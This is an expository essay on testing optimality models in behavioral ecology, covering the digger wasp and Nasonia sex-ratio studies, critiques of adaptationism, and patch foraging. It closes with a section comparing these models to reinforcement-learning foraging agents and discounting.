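The researcher first checks whether the model predicts the right number, within sampling error, and then whether individuals differ in how well they fit the prediction.

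The hummingbirds with flowers two seconds apart show why the second check is necessary. Their best stay was three seconds. If half the birds always stayed two seconds and half always stayed four, the average would match the prediction, but every bird would get less energy than it could. Selection for the best stay should have eliminated both kinds of bird, so either something else interfered or the model is wrong about what is best.

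To detect this, the researcher has to time each bird repeatedly, because a bird that stays two seconds at one flower may stay four at the next. The researcher then checks whether the birds differ from one another by more than the variation in each bird's own times would explain. With short-lived animals, the researcher can instead breed a strain from a single female and measure many of its members.

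The possible results support these claims:

| Fit to the prediction | Individuals fit equally well | Individuals differ in fit | Only averages recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right number | U, I and O | U and I | U and I |
| Right direction, wrong number | U and I | U and I | U and I |
| Wrong direction and wrong number | U at most | U at most | U at most |

A study that records only averages therefore cannot support O, however precise it is. Most of the studies that Orzack and Sober examined recorded only averages and tested only the direction of an effect. Others either tested a quantitative prediction or compared individuals, but did not do both.

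The middle row seems to overstate the evidence for selection, because a hummingbird that stays longer only out of fatigue would also fit the predicted direction. A result in that direction supports I only if the researcher has some reason to rule out such byproducts.

### When the best choice depends on what others do

The distinction between averages and individuals is clearest in game models, where the best behavior depends on what the rest of the population is doing. One example is the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female digs a burrow, stocks it with katydids, lays an egg on them and seals the entrance. Wasps abandon some of their burrows, so another female can avoid digging by entering an existing one. But the owner may still be using it, which can lead to a dangerous fight. As Richard Dawkins explains in *The group delusion* (2010), when too many females enter existing burrows,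 fewer new ones get dug and a given burrow is more likely to be occupied.

Suppose digging yields a wasp 1 egg per week and entering yields 1.6 − 1.5p, where p is the proportion of the population's nesting decisions that are to enter. If p is 20%, entering yields 1.3 eggs and selection favors it. If p is 60%, entering yields only 0.7 and selection favors digging. The two yield the same at 40%, so the population should settle there.

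A population of wasps could enter burrows 40% of the time and dig them 60% of the time in two ways. Four females in ten might always enter while the rest always dig, or every female might enter 40% of the time at random. An observer who counted only how many burrows the wasps dug and entered could not tell these populations apart. Orzack and Sober call the 40% mix an evolutionarily stable state of the population. They reserve the term evolutionarily stable strategy for the case where each female enters 40% of the time.

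When exactly 40% of a population's decisions are to enter, a female who mixes does no better than one who specializes, but chance keeps moving a finite population away from that point. If half of all decisions are to enter, entering yields 0.85 eggs and the average female gets 0.925, whereas a female who enters 40% of the time averages 0.94. If 30% of decisions are to enter, the population average is 1.045 and hers is 1.06. She does better than average in both cases, so selection should gradually favor mixing. Her advantage is only about 1.5%, though, and it shrinks as the population approaches 40%, so a population of specialists could last a long time.

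For Orzack and Sober, finding specialists would support I but not O, because selection would explain the proportion of each type in the population but not why one female digs and another enters. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, does not count a stable mix of specialists against his own version of adaptationism. His version is about the power of selection and doesn't require each individual to be optimal. This disagreement is about how to define adaptationism, so more wasp data would not resolve it.

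### Digger wasps in two populations

Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins (1979), in *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp*, tested two game theory models on field records from New Hampshire and Michigan. In the first model, some wasps founded nests and did better when others joined them, but the data decisively contradicted this. In the second, each wasp either dug a burrow or entered an existing one. Wasps that entered could not tell abandoned burrows from occupied ones, so two females shared a burrow only by accident.

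The digging and entering model passed a quantitative test in New Hampshire but did not fit in Michigan. For New Hampshire, Orzack and Sober calculated a chi-squared value of 0.608 for the difference between predicted and observed behavior. If the model were exactly right, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 44% of the time.

Brockmann and Dawkins (1979), in *Joint Nesting in a Digger Wasp as an Evolutionarily Stable Preadaptation*, compared the records of individually marked females. A female typically chooses between digging a burrow and entering an existing one about 12 times in her six-week adult life, and the females did not differ significantly in how often they did each. Nor did the choice depend on a wasp's size, the time of season or how her last nest had turned out. These checks matter because, if small wasps had entered burrows only because they were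 bad at digging, the proportion entering would have reflected the range of body sizes and not a mixed strategy.

Orzack and Sober concluded that O was a reasonable description of nesting in New Hampshire. The evidence is good but weaker than it may look, because the researchers tried two models on two populations and got one quantitative match. A match on a single attempt would have been stronger evidence.

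With only 12 decisions per female, a test can also miss real differences between females. If half the females in a study enter 30% of the time and the other half 50%, a standard test on 30 females making 12 decisions each would miss the difference about half the time. Orzack and Sober recognized that too few measurements make individuals look alike and so favor O, which is why they wanted researchers to agree on standard sample sizes.

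### How many sons a wasp should have

The other set of studies concerned sex ratios. In many parasitic wasps, the young mate where they hatch, and then the females leave to lay eggs elsewhere. Biologists call this local mate competition, because brothers compete for the same few females. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton analyzed it in 1967. If a mother lays her eggs alone, her sons can mate only with her daughters, so extra sons gain her nothing.

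Suppose instead that two mothers lay 20 eggs each in the same place. We can measure a mother's success by adding the number of her daughters to the number of females her sons fertilize. If both mothers have 10 sons and 10 daughters, each scores 20. If one of them switches to 5 sons and 15 daughters, her sons are a third of the males and fertilize a third of the 25 females, so she scores 23.3. That is more than mothers score in places where both have 10 sons, so her strategy spreads.

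Once every mother has 5 sons, each mother scores 30, and none can score higher by changing her number of sons. A mother who switched to 4 or 6 sons would score 29.8, and one who switched to 10 would score 26.7.

For n mothers with broods of equal size, let r be the proportion of sons that the others have and x the proportion that one mother has. Her score per egg is

W(x) = (1 − x) + x[(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [x + (n − 1)r]

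The first term counts her daughters, and the second counts the females that her sons fertilize. The stable proportion is the value of r at which she gains nothing by being different, so we set the derivative of W to zero at x = r. This gives Hamilton's formula:

r = (n − 1) / 2n

The formula needs a correction for wasps, because an unfertilized wasp egg develops into a male and a fertilized egg into a female. A son gets all his genes from his mother, while a daughter also gets genes from her father. With this much inbreeding, the father is often the mother's brother, so he passes on copies of some of her genes. This makes daughters more valuable to the mother and lowers the best proportion of sons to (n − 1)(2n − 1) / [n(4n − 1)].

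| Mothers laying together | Sons, Hamilton's formula | Sons, corrected for wasp genetics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% |

The zero in the first row means as few sons as will fertilize all the daughters. Taking it literally causes a statistical problem, because a standard chi-squared test divides by the expected number of males. If that number is zero, a single son makes the test statistic infinite, and in many species lone females almost always produce some sons. The result of the test therefore depends partly on how the researcher measures fit.

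Judging fit by eye is worse, because people can reach different verdicts on the same data. Orzack and Sober quote three verdicts on sex-ratio data that John Werren published in 1980. One textbook said the data met the predictions with "incredible precision". Another plotted the data without some of the points that deviated most and described a close match. A third reviewer saw "a great deal of scatter".

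### Twelve strains of *Nasonia*

Orzack and his colleagues bred 12 strains of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, each from a single female taken from the same population. They tested several females from each strain in three situations: laying eggs alone, alongside different numbers of other females, and on a host that another female had already used.

In the last of these situations, a female who adds only a few eggs should have mostly sons. If the first mother left 18 daughters and 2 sons, a second mother who adds two sons can expect them to fertilize 9 females, for a score of 9. She would score about 7.3 with one son and one daughter, and 2 with two daughters.

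Most strains followed the predicted trends in all three situations but did not match the predicted values. The researchers judged how females responded to the number of other mothers by calculating the rank correlation between each strain's sex ratios and the predicted ones, with 1 being a perfect match. No strain met their criterion, which was a 95% confidence interval that reached 0.95.

A rank correlation has its own faults, because it uses only the order of the values. A strain that always had half the predicted proportion of sons would score a perfect 1, and a strain with the right averages could score lower if its broods varied a lot. But the researchers also found significant differences between strains in all three situations, and that result does not depend on the 0.95 cutoff.

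Orzack and Sober concluded that I was a reasonable description of these sex ratios and that O was not. Since each strain came from one female in the same population, the differences between strains are probably inherited. They thought it likely, but unproven, that genetic constraints had kept selection from bringing every wasp to the best sex ratio. The population may also have lacked the time to reach that ratio, or the model may have covered only one trait when selection was acting on several.

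Sex ratios in fig wasps show a similar pattern. Millstein reports in *Adaptationism and Optimality* that Edward Herre and colleagues found these ratios usually follow Hamilton's trend but seldom match his numbers. Herre and colleagues argued that neither result means much until researchers have also tested the model's assumptions. For example, if some males mate away from where they hatched, the best proportion of sons is higher than the formula gives, so a population that appears to have too many sons might have the right number.

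### Fifty studies and an overall verdict

Orzack and Sober proposed that biologists run 40 or 50 studies with this structure and count the results. They thought that if 45 of 50 traits turned out to be locally optimal, biologists could conclude that adaptationism was correct. They compared the effort to a far cheaper Human Genome Project and thought it might take about ten years.

Orzack and Sober expected some of the data to exist already. For instance, the ratio of men to women at the age when people begin to have children fits an optimality model, and comparisons of families had found no inherited differences in the tendency to have sons or daughters. They considered O a reasonable conclusion in that case.

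In 1996 the philosopher Robert Brandon and the biologist Mark Rausher published a critique that accepted the project's aim but not its method. One of their objections was that the test favored adaptationism. A selection-only model that fits the data counts as a success for selection, even if a drift-only model would fit equally well.

Orzack and Sober had partly answered this in 1994, when they wrote that an optimal explanation has no precedence over others and that a tie between explanations requires more evidence. But as Godfrey-Smith points out, they left this requirement out of their main statement of the test, where it would be easy to add. He suggests comparing a selection model with rival models of similar complexity, so that no model fits better merely because it has more adjustable parameters.

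According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brandon and Rausher also objected to any use of optimality models for this purpose, because whether a trait is locally optimal is a separate question from how important selection was. In the stable mix of specialists, selection could be the only force that determined how many wasps enter and how many dig, but the trait would still fail the test for O. If many traits failed in this way, the count would be low even though drift and constraints had little effect on the populations.

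Another objection was that whether O is true depends on when the explanation starts. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, illustrates this with a population that contains three variants of a trait. The fittest variant is rare and disappears by chance, and selection then spreads the second fittest. Selection fully explains what happened after the loss, but drift is also part of the explanation if we start earlier. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting when all the relevant variants existed, which would include the loss.

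This works for a single trait, but Zhang argues that it makes the overall count hard to interpret. One test might cover a laboratory bacterial population's ability to feed on citrate, which researchers first saw in 2003. Another might cover the vision of the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish whose adaptation to the deep began up to 200 million years ago. Each would count once, and Zhang sees no principled way to weight them differently.

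Orzack and Sober responded to their critics in 1996 and, as Zhang notes, continued to defend the scientific value of the test. Their original paper had acknowledged that a trait might have become optimal in an ancestral species and then simply been inherited. They left that possibility for studies of evolutionary trees to test, so passing the two-part test does not by itself establish a trait's history.

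### Why nobody ran the program

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which Orzack co-wrote in 2010, still listed only the digger wasp and *Nasonia* studies as meeting the requirements. Zhang reported in 2022 that biologists had not carried out the project in the 28 years since Orzack and Sober proposed it.

Zhang thinks they could not have carried it out properly, because nobody can draw a representative sample of traits. There is no complete list of traits to sample from, and biologists don't agree on whether the eyes of two species are one trait or two. Biologists also tend to study traits that already look well designed, so a count of published studies would partly reflect their interests.

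Zhang also complains that Orzack and Sober never justified the number of studies, but that is a lesser problem. With a random sample, 45 successes out of 50 would put the true proportion between about 78% and 97%, and even 33 successes would be fairly strong evidence of a majority. Random sampling is difficult for a claim about all traits. It would be much less difficult for a narrower question, such as how many parasitic wasp species with local mate competition have optimal sex ratios, because biologists could list the species and choose among them at random.

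Biologists may also have had little need to know whether every individual behaves optimally. Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, distinguishes a strong use of optimality models, showing that selection was the only important influence on a trait, from a weak use, describing correctly what selection contributed. She argues that biologists seldom intend the strong use. As evidence, she notes that they check whether the trait is heritable and whether the assumed costs and benefits are right, but rarely whether the animals have reached the optimum. Parker's work on dung flies fits this description, since he could learn how the time needed to find females affected how long males copulated without showing that every male stopped at the best moment.

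Researchers who want to know whether a particular behavior is optimal may need little extra work to compare individuals. Orzack and Sober suspected that many biologists already measured the same animals repeatedly but ignored the differences between them. In the coin-collecting experiment by Simonelli and colleagues, each player played repeated games and had a separate optimum. The data could therefore show whether all the players fell short of their own optimum to a similar degree, or whether some had found the best strategy while others had not.

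## Whether a failed prediction can count against adaptation

A researcher whose optimality model fails can usually repair it and still believe that selection shaped the behavior. When Cowie's great tits stayed too long in each patch, he added the energy cost of travel. When gannets proved able to raise two chicks, Lack suggested that their environment had changed. Critics conclude that no observation could count against adaptation, so a successful prediction can't support it either. Defenders accept part of this but think the critics have misunderstood what the tests are for.

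### Danger to the nest

Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, discussed Gordon Orians's study of birds that carry food back to a nest. In a theory developed with N. E. Pearson, Orians reasoned that a bird that takes every item it meets may spend more energy on the round trip than the food contains. A bird that takes only the largest items may search for so long that it also loses energy. The best policy is between these two. Orians found that the birds' choices were biased toward the best size but did not reach it. He explained that the birds were compromising between gathering energy and returning quickly, because predators can attack young left alone.

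Lewontin pointed out how easily a researcher can find such a compromise. Egbert Leigh had calculated the best shape for a sponge that feeds by filtering water, and real sponges matched it. If they hadn't, Lewontin wrote, somebody might have called their shape a compromise between feeding and resisting small fish that nibble at them. In a 1979 essay, he and Stephen Jay Gould accused adaptationists of replacing each failed adaptive story with another.

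Maynard Smith argued in his 1978 review that researchers may change a model that fails, but may not then claim that the same data confirm the new version. The new version needs its own test. For example, if danger to the young explains the gap, the gap should shrink while a mate guards the nest and widen when predators are nearby.

The explanation has to be stated precisely, because danger to the young while a parent is away doesn't always favor smaller loads. Suppose the parent flies straight out again after each delivery, and every second away from the nest is equally dangerous for the young. Time spent flying is then as dangerous as time spent feeding, so the danger doesn't affect the best load. Danger does favor smaller loads if, for example, it grows with the length of each absence.

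The table uses the invented patch from the earlier examples, which holds 100 J and takes 9 seconds to half empty. In the third column, each trip carries a penalty of 0.02 J times the square of the seconds away. The last column uses a different revision, from *The Loading Effect in Central Place Foraging Wheatears (Oenanthe oenanthe L.)*. If flying takes more energy per second than searching, a bird may maximize energy delivered per joule used. In the table, flying takes twice as much energy per second as searching.

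| Round-trip flight | Best load, energy per second | Best load, with danger to the nest | Best load, energy per joule spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 40 J | 39 J | 49 J |
| 16 s | 57 J | 52 J | 65 J |
| 36 s | 67 J | 56 J | 74 J |

By choosing between these revisions, a researcher could explain a load that was too small or too large at any one distance, which supports Lewontin's complaint. But the revisions make different predictions as the distance varies. Including danger to the nest hardly changes the predicted load from a nearby patch but lowers it by 11 J for the farthest patch, while changing the currency raises it by 7 to 9 J at every distance.

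*Nest Defense and Central Place Foraging* (Martindale, 1982) built defense into its model from the start and also predicted smaller loads and shorter visits, with a stronger effect farther from the nest. If defense is important enough, the bird should bring back less food from distant patches than from near ones. Kacelnik's starlings did the reverse, so finding this pattern at dangerous nests would be much better evidence for defense than the original gap. The theoretical model in *Nest defensibility decreases home-range size in central place foragers* (Lameris, Brown and colleagues, 2018) suggests another check, because it predicts that parents search a smaller area when their nests are at greater risk, unless food is plentiful.

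### Whether behavior divides into separate problems

Pierce and Ollason wanted to show that better tests would not fix the method. They ranked their eight objections from most to least important and argued each as if readers had rejected the ones before it. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987), in *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*, replied that most of the case rested on a misreading of what optimality modelers claim.

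Pierce and Ollason first object to dividing behavior into activities. A model that assumes an animal maximizes its feeding rate treats feeding as independent of everything else the animal does. If the animal also has to watch for hawks, they argued, there is no reason to expect it to maximize either food or safety. A biologist could say that the real activity is feeding while avoiding hawks, but would know this only after seeing that the animal didn't maximize its feeding rate. Pierce and Ollason concluded that "activities" are artifacts of how biologists look at animals.

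Lewontin had made a similar point about zebras. Longer leg bones might help a zebra outrun lions but break more easily or take more energy to grow. He warned that if biologists can't consider one trait and one problem at a time, they can say only that the whole organism suits its whole environment.

Stearns and Schmid-Hempel answered that modelers have a much more sophisticated view of organisms and their constraints than the critique implied. The model in *Fatness and fitness*, for example, doesn't require feeding and safety to be independent, because it minimizes total deaths from starvation and predation. No model can include every interaction, but researchers can find out which ones matter. Allowing for rival males barely changed the predicted copulation time of dung flies, whereas foragers in Nonacs's simulations did much worse when they ignored predators and their own energy reserves.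 The objection therefore defeats a model that considers only energy when a bird is surrounded by hawks, but not one that also accounts for predation.

Pierce and Ollason next objected that evolution doesn't solve problems, because the problems don't stay the same. The vertebrate eye contributed to fitness at each stage of its evolution, but not always in the same way. Even in a constant environment, the animals' own evolution changes what selection favors. On this view, a biologist who looks at the finished eye and names the problem it solved is only redescribing what the eye does.

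Stearns and Schmid-Hempel defended terms such as "adaptation" as useful for explaining patterns and making predictions. A model of staying time also needs much less history than the objection implies. It requires that hummingbirds have had roughly the same options and payoffs for long enough for selection to act, which need not mean millions of years. Game models also allow the payoffs to change as the population changes.

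An example of Lewontin's shows the risk of inferring a currency from what looks like good design. In a population of 100 insects that has reached the limit of its food supply, a mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread. The food still supports only 100 adults, so the extra young die. A mutation that halves the food each insect needs will also spread, and the population will grow to 200. A biologist who assumed that selection improves the use of food would be wrong about the first mutation.

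Pierce and Ollason also doubted that animals would reach an optimum even if selection favored it. Besides lag and genetics, they cited models of learning in which an animal would need infinite time to reach the behavior that the marginal value theorem predicts. But an animal that never quite reaches the best leaving time may soon get close to it, and missing by a second or two usually does little harm.

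### Functions chosen to fit

Pierce and Ollason argued that for any behavior, a biologist can find some function it performs optimally and many others it doesn't. Maynard Smith had accepted that researchers assume optimality and test only whether a behavior serves a specific function. Pierce and Ollason took this to mean that there can be no evidence for optimal foraging.

They were right that the general claim is untestable, but they thought the specific claims were untestable too. To test whether a behavior maximizes energy intake, a researcher has to know what options the animal has and which features of its environment matter to it. They argued that the researcher can learn these only from the animal's behavior, and so can always choose options and features that make the hypothesis fit.

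Stearns and Schmid-Hempel replied that every science has circular axioms at its base, and that in any specific model "fitness" has a concrete technical meaning that is rarely circular. Lewontin had partly answered the circularity charge himself. He argued that an engineering analysis can identify which of two zebras runs faster and should therefore escape more lions, which predicts which one will leave more offspring before anyone counts them.

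Researchers can learn about an animal from its behavior without circularity if that behavior is different from the one they want to predict. For example, an experimenter could measure how often great tits confuse two kinds of mealworm in a simple discrimination test, and use that error rate to predict which mealworms the birds will accept from a conveyor belt. Schmid-Hempel and his colleagues showed how to compare functions fairly by testing two currencies whose predictions for honeybees differed so much that the same behavior could not fit both.

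The objection does hold against a model that a researcher has adjusted to fit a single number. Fitting each adjustable quantity requires at least one observation, and only further observations can test the fitted model.

Stearns and Schmid-Hempel agreed with Pierce and Ollason only toward the end of the list, particularly on some of the problems in analyzing foraging behavior, but said these problems were not new. This part of the critique concerns how researchers tested the models. Some used animals that violated the model's assumptions, or tested predictions that rival models shared. Others made the model fit their data only by amending it, which Pierce and Ollason compared to adding epicycles, the small extra circles that astronomers once used to make planets appear to orbit the earth.

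They also noted that two wrong assumptions can cancel out. Suppose a bird uses an extra 1 J for each second of flight. On a 16-second trip, this raises the best stay from 12 seconds to 15.5. Including the danger to the nest given in the table brings it back down to about 12. A model that left out both would still predict the right stay for this trip, but for a 36-second trip it would predict 18 seconds when the best stay was about 15.

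The two sides were closer on what to do after a failed prediction than their language suggests. Pierce and Ollason accepted that the failure might come from a false assumption rather than the basic premise, but insisted that researchers confirm this by testing alternative models. Maynard Smith had asked for much the same thing nine years earlier.

### The bet on genetics

Everything so far assumes that if a behavior is best, selection can produce it. In 1984, the biologist Alan Grafen named this assumption the phenotypic gambit, a phenotype being an organism's observable traits. The researcher treats each behavior as if it had its own gene variant, passed exactly from parent to offspring, and had had a chance to spread. It is a gambit because the researcher gives up genetic realism in exchange for a model that doesn't require knowing which genes affect the behavior. According to Orzack and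 Sober's *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, the justification is the idea that selection will overcome any genetic or developmental obstacle.

The sickle-cell variant, which helps people who have one copy and harms those who have two, shows that selection sometimes can't give every individual the best trait. The same thing could happen to the hummingbirds whose flowers are two seconds apart and who do best by staying three seconds at each flower. Suppose a single gene with two variants, A and B, controls how long the birds stay, and only birds with one copy of each variant stay three seconds. Suppose also that the birds mate at random and that each bird's number of surviving offspring is proportional to its energy intake.

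Let q be the proportion of B among all copies of the gene. Selection stops changing q when the average bird carrying a copy of A does as well as the average bird carrying a copy of B:

1.75(1 − q) + 1.80q = 1.80(1 − q) + 1.667q

The solution is about 27%, which gives this population:

| Copies of the gene | Seconds at each flower | Energy per second | Share of birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two A | 2 | 1.75 | 53% |
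| One of each | 3 | 1.80 | 40% |
| Two B | 4 | 1.67 | 7% |

Most of the birds don't stay for the optimal three seconds, and the average stay is 2.5 seconds. A researcher who saw only the average might decide that flowers are dangerous and add that danger to the model. The revised model would fit, although the original currency and constraints were correct. Breeding the birds would reveal the mistake. When two three-second birds mate, on average only half of their young should stay three seconds, while a quarter stay two and a quarter stay four.

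If the flowers were eight seconds apart, the best stay would be four seconds. Variant B would then take over, and every bird would match the model. So the same genetics can make a prediction fail in one habitat but not in another.

A new mutation could also remove the obstacle. If a variant made its carriers stay three seconds whatever other variant they had, they would gain 1.80 J per second, compared with a population average of 1.76, and the variant would tend to spread. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, cites a general result of this kind by Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who showed that evolution tends to converge on local optima in the long term, even when many genes affect a trait. But the right mutation may take a long time to appear, as the persistence of the sickle-cell variant shows.

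Birch (2015) examined two attempts to prove in general that selection maximizes something, and concluded that neither establishes a biologically significant principle. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, and showing that those conditions were present when a particular trait evolved. For the hummingbirds, this would mean checking whether birds that stay three seconds have young that do the same. The gambit may be a reasonable assumption for most behaviors, but a researcher who hasn't checked it can't tell whether a failed prediction is due to the currency or the genes.

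### Models without adaptationism

Potochnik argues that optimality models still have a purpose even if selection often falls short of the optimum. In their weak use, the models describe only what selection contributed to a trait, so a moderate mismatch between the predicted and observed trait need not count against them.

To address the concern that this makes the models even harder to refute, Potochnik says researchers should test a model's parts separately, including which alternatives the animals could have evolved and whether selection has had enough time to act. Parker did some of this for another of the dung fly's decisions, how long a male should wait at one cowpat before leaving for the next. Most males left early and a few stayed much longer. Parker measured how often females arrived at pats of different ages and how long males took to find a new pat. The measurements confirmed that,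 given what the other males did, each male had the same reproductive opportunity.

A model can also be right about selection and still be of little use. Suppose kangaroos would do better by running on two legs than by leaping. They would still be unlikely to evolve running, because the first changes toward it would make them worse at getting around. A model that included running would correctly describe the advantage of a gait that selection would be unlikely to produce.

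Potochnik adds that a carefully built model can be informative when it fails. When the sex ratios of *Nasonia* wasps didn't fit the optimal values, Orzack proposed that a female detects earlier visitors by a chemical they leave on the host, and responds to it imprecisely. A small first brood would leave a weak signal, so the next female would still produce mostly daughters. The idea still needed evidence, but without a calculated optimum, nobody would have known there was a discrepancy to explain.

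Rice also wants to keep the models but objects to Potochnik's account of how they explain. Potochnik thinks an optimality model describes one part of the causal process that produced a trait, while Rice argues that it doesn't describe a process at all. Lapwings, for example, walk a few paces, stop and scan for insects. A longer walk brings more unsearched ground into view, up to the width of the bird's field of vision, but uses more energy. The best distance is the one at which one more step would use as much energy as it gains. This calculation includes no ancestors, mutations or generations. It explains the behavior by showing which distance evolution would settle on given the trade-off, regardless of the steps that led there.

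This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the problem kept changing while the eye evolved, provided that the trade-off has lasted long enough for the population to reach equilibrium. But Rice warns that a correct prediction doesn't show that the trade-off in the model is the one that shaped the trait. Researchers need independent evidence for that. For the lapwings, this would mean measuring the energy used in walking and the insects found after walks of different lengths. Rice and Potochnik disagree about what kind of explanation a model gives, but they would ask a field biologist for much the same measurements.

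How much a failed prediction matters also depends on which version of adaptationism someone holds. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three, none of which implies another:

- Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that biologists can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism is the claim that the apparent design of organisms is biology's most important question and that selection is the answer.
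- Methodological adaptationism is the advice to begin studying an organism by looking for adaptation and good design.

Many failed predictions are evidence against empirical adaptationism, at least if the models' other assumptions were sound. Biologists can also test the view by comparing species. If selection readily overrides ancestry, species should often resemble distant relatives with similar ways of life more than close relatives with different ones.

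Failed predictions hardly affect explanatory adaptationism, the view that apparent design is the most important question in biology and that selection answers it. Godfrey-Smith suggests that Richard Dawkins holds this view without holding empirical adaptationism. Dawkins can accept that chance explains most genetic change at the molecular level, because he thinks selection explains the part worth explaining. Whether apparent design is the most important question depends partly on what people find interesting, so counting successes and failures in foraging studies could not settle it.

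Methodological adaptationism, the advice to look for the optimum first, has to be judged by its results. The advice could be good even if animals often miss the optimum, because the size and direction of the miss may reveal a constraint that would otherwise be hard to find. The biologist Ernst Mayr defended the approach on its record in 1983, writing that every advance in physiology had come from asking what a structure is for. Pierce and Ollason's last objection was to this kind of defense. They thought appeals to usefulness excused failure, and that the theory encouraged people to misinterpret the data it led them to collect.

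### What would count against the method

Each of these arguments concerns something that researchers can measure or vary, such as danger at the nest or the inheritance of staying times, so none of them shows that optimality modeling can't work. But they do show that a repaired model deserves little confidence until somebody has made those measurements. Orians's explanation was only a hypothesis when he proposed it. The revised dung fly model had better support, because researchers had based the correction on dissections.

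Repeated failures could still count against the method. If researchers kept revising their models, and the new versions predicted fresh data no better than the old ones or than models without selection, it would be reasonable to stop looking for an omitted factor. The patch model comes closest to this. It failed most of the quantitative tests that Nonacs reviewed, and the proposed repairs, which include predators, uncertainty and imprecise timing, each fit some animals and not others. A fair test would measure these factors in an untested species and publish the predicted staying time before anyone timed the animals.

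## Trained agents whose reward is known

Researchers who train an artificial forager can calculate its best staying time before it starts moving. They built its world, so they know what earns reward, how far apart the patches are and what the forager can sense. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts by trial and error and training adjusts it to earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network with many layers, and training changes the strengths of its connections.

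### How the terms carry over

Each part of an optimality model has a counterpart here, although none of them matches perfectly:

| Optimality model | Reinforcement learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | Reward | Biologists guess the currency, while engineers write the reward down |
| Strategy set | All the policies the network could follow | Training may never try the best one |
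| Constraints | The network's design, the information it receives, and how much it discounts later rewards | Discounting also changes what training maximizes |
| Heredity | The training method | Training adjusts one network, while selection sorts among many animals |
| Individuals | Separate training runs | Runs don't breed or compete |

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it comes, usually by a fixed percentage per time step. It limits how far ahead an agent looks, but it also partly defines the currency, because an agent that discounts heavily maximizes something other than its total score.

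Another reason currency and reward match only loosely is that selection shapes animals over generations, but they also learn during their lives from food, pain and other reinforcers. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* treats a reinforcer as a predictor of fitness, not as fitness itself. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, point out that much of evolutionary biology assumes animals inherit their best strategies, although many animals depend heavily on learning. Training reward shapes the agent, as selection does, and the agent receives it from moment to moment, as an animal receives food. On either comparison, the agent may end up pursuing something other than the reward that shaped it.

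A forager's information is easier to account for in a simulation than in the wild. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (2026) compares simulated foragers that have to learn about their patches with an "oracle" that knows the true rates and uses the marginal value theorem to decide when to leave. The difference in intake is the amount the learners lose by not knowing the rates. A biologist studying wild animals could only estimate this loss.

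Researchers need several training runs, just as biologists need several animals, because runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different agents. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents with the same network design, environment and training method succeeded in about 26% to 67% of tests, although their training records looked similar. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward schemes with three runs each. Under one scheme, the measured effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third, and results varied more between runs than between schemes. Someone who had trained one agent per scheme could easily have attributed a chance difference to the reward.

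### Foragers that discount the future

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, gave trained agents a standard patch problem. Each agent moved around a flat, simulated 32-by-32-meter world with two patches. It earned reward at every step inside a patch, but the reward shrank by about 1% per step. Entering one patch refilled the other. The patches darkened as they ran down, so an agent could see how much reward was left. The distance between the patches varied from 5 to 12 meters during training, and the researchers tested the agents at 6, 8, 10 and 12 meters.

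Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount settings. On average, the agents left a patch after 122 steps and took 58 steps to reach the other one. They stayed about ten steps longer for each extra meter between patches, which is the direction the marginal value theorem predicts. But they stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the theorem's optimum, and most of the animals in Nonacs's review also stayed too long. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers calculated the optimum from the reward each agent earned. An agent that overstays earns less, which makes the calculated optimal departure later than the true one.

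The theorem counts a reward now and a reward later as equal, but these agents had trained with discounting. Like a bird that overvalues immediate food, an agent that discounts should stay longer. Suppose it stays n steps in every patch and travels τ steps between them, the reward in a patch declines at a rate λ per step, and the discount rate is δ per step. Counted from the moment it enters a patch, the discounted value of all its future reward is proportional to

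V(n) = [1 − e^(−(λ+δ)n)] / [1 − e^(−δ(n+τ))]

The top line is the discounted reward from one patch, and the bottom line accounts for the endless series of patches after it. With λ = 0.01, as in the experiment, these are the values of n that make V largest:

| Travel between patches | Best stay, no discounting | Best stay, 0.5% discount per step | Best stay, 1% discount per step |
|---|---|---|---|
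| 25 steps | 63 steps | 68 steps | 74 steps |
| 50 steps | 86 steps | 96 steps | 109 steps |
| 100 steps | 115 steps | 137 steps | 166 steps |

Wispinski and colleagues recalculated the optimum by simulation, using each agent's own discount setting. The average gap fell from 15.8 steps to 0.9, which was not significantly different from zero.

Cowie removed a similar discrepancy for his great tits by adding the energy used in travel to his model, but he hadn't measured how much his birds used. Wispinski and colleagues chose the discount settings before training, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They also varied the settings, and agents that gave more weight to later rewards came closer to the undiscounted optimum, as they should if discounting caused the overstaying.

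It takes much more work to identify a missing cost in an animal. Besides predators and uncertainty, the cause of overstaying might be that effort doesn't rise in proportion to travel time, as *Reward Maximization Assessed Using a Sequential Patch Depletion Task* notes. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, needed five foraging experiments to narrow down the explanations for overstaying in rats that pressed a lever for sugar water:

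- When the researchers doubled both the rewards and the delays, which leaves the rate of reward unchanged, the rats stayed for about two more presses per patch. They were therefore not simply maximizing a rate.
- When the researchers moved three seconds of delay from after the reward to before it, the rats left about two presses earlier. If the rats had merely undervalued large rewards, the move should have made no difference.
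- When the delay after the reward was longer, a second group of rats left earlier, so they weren't ignoring that delay.

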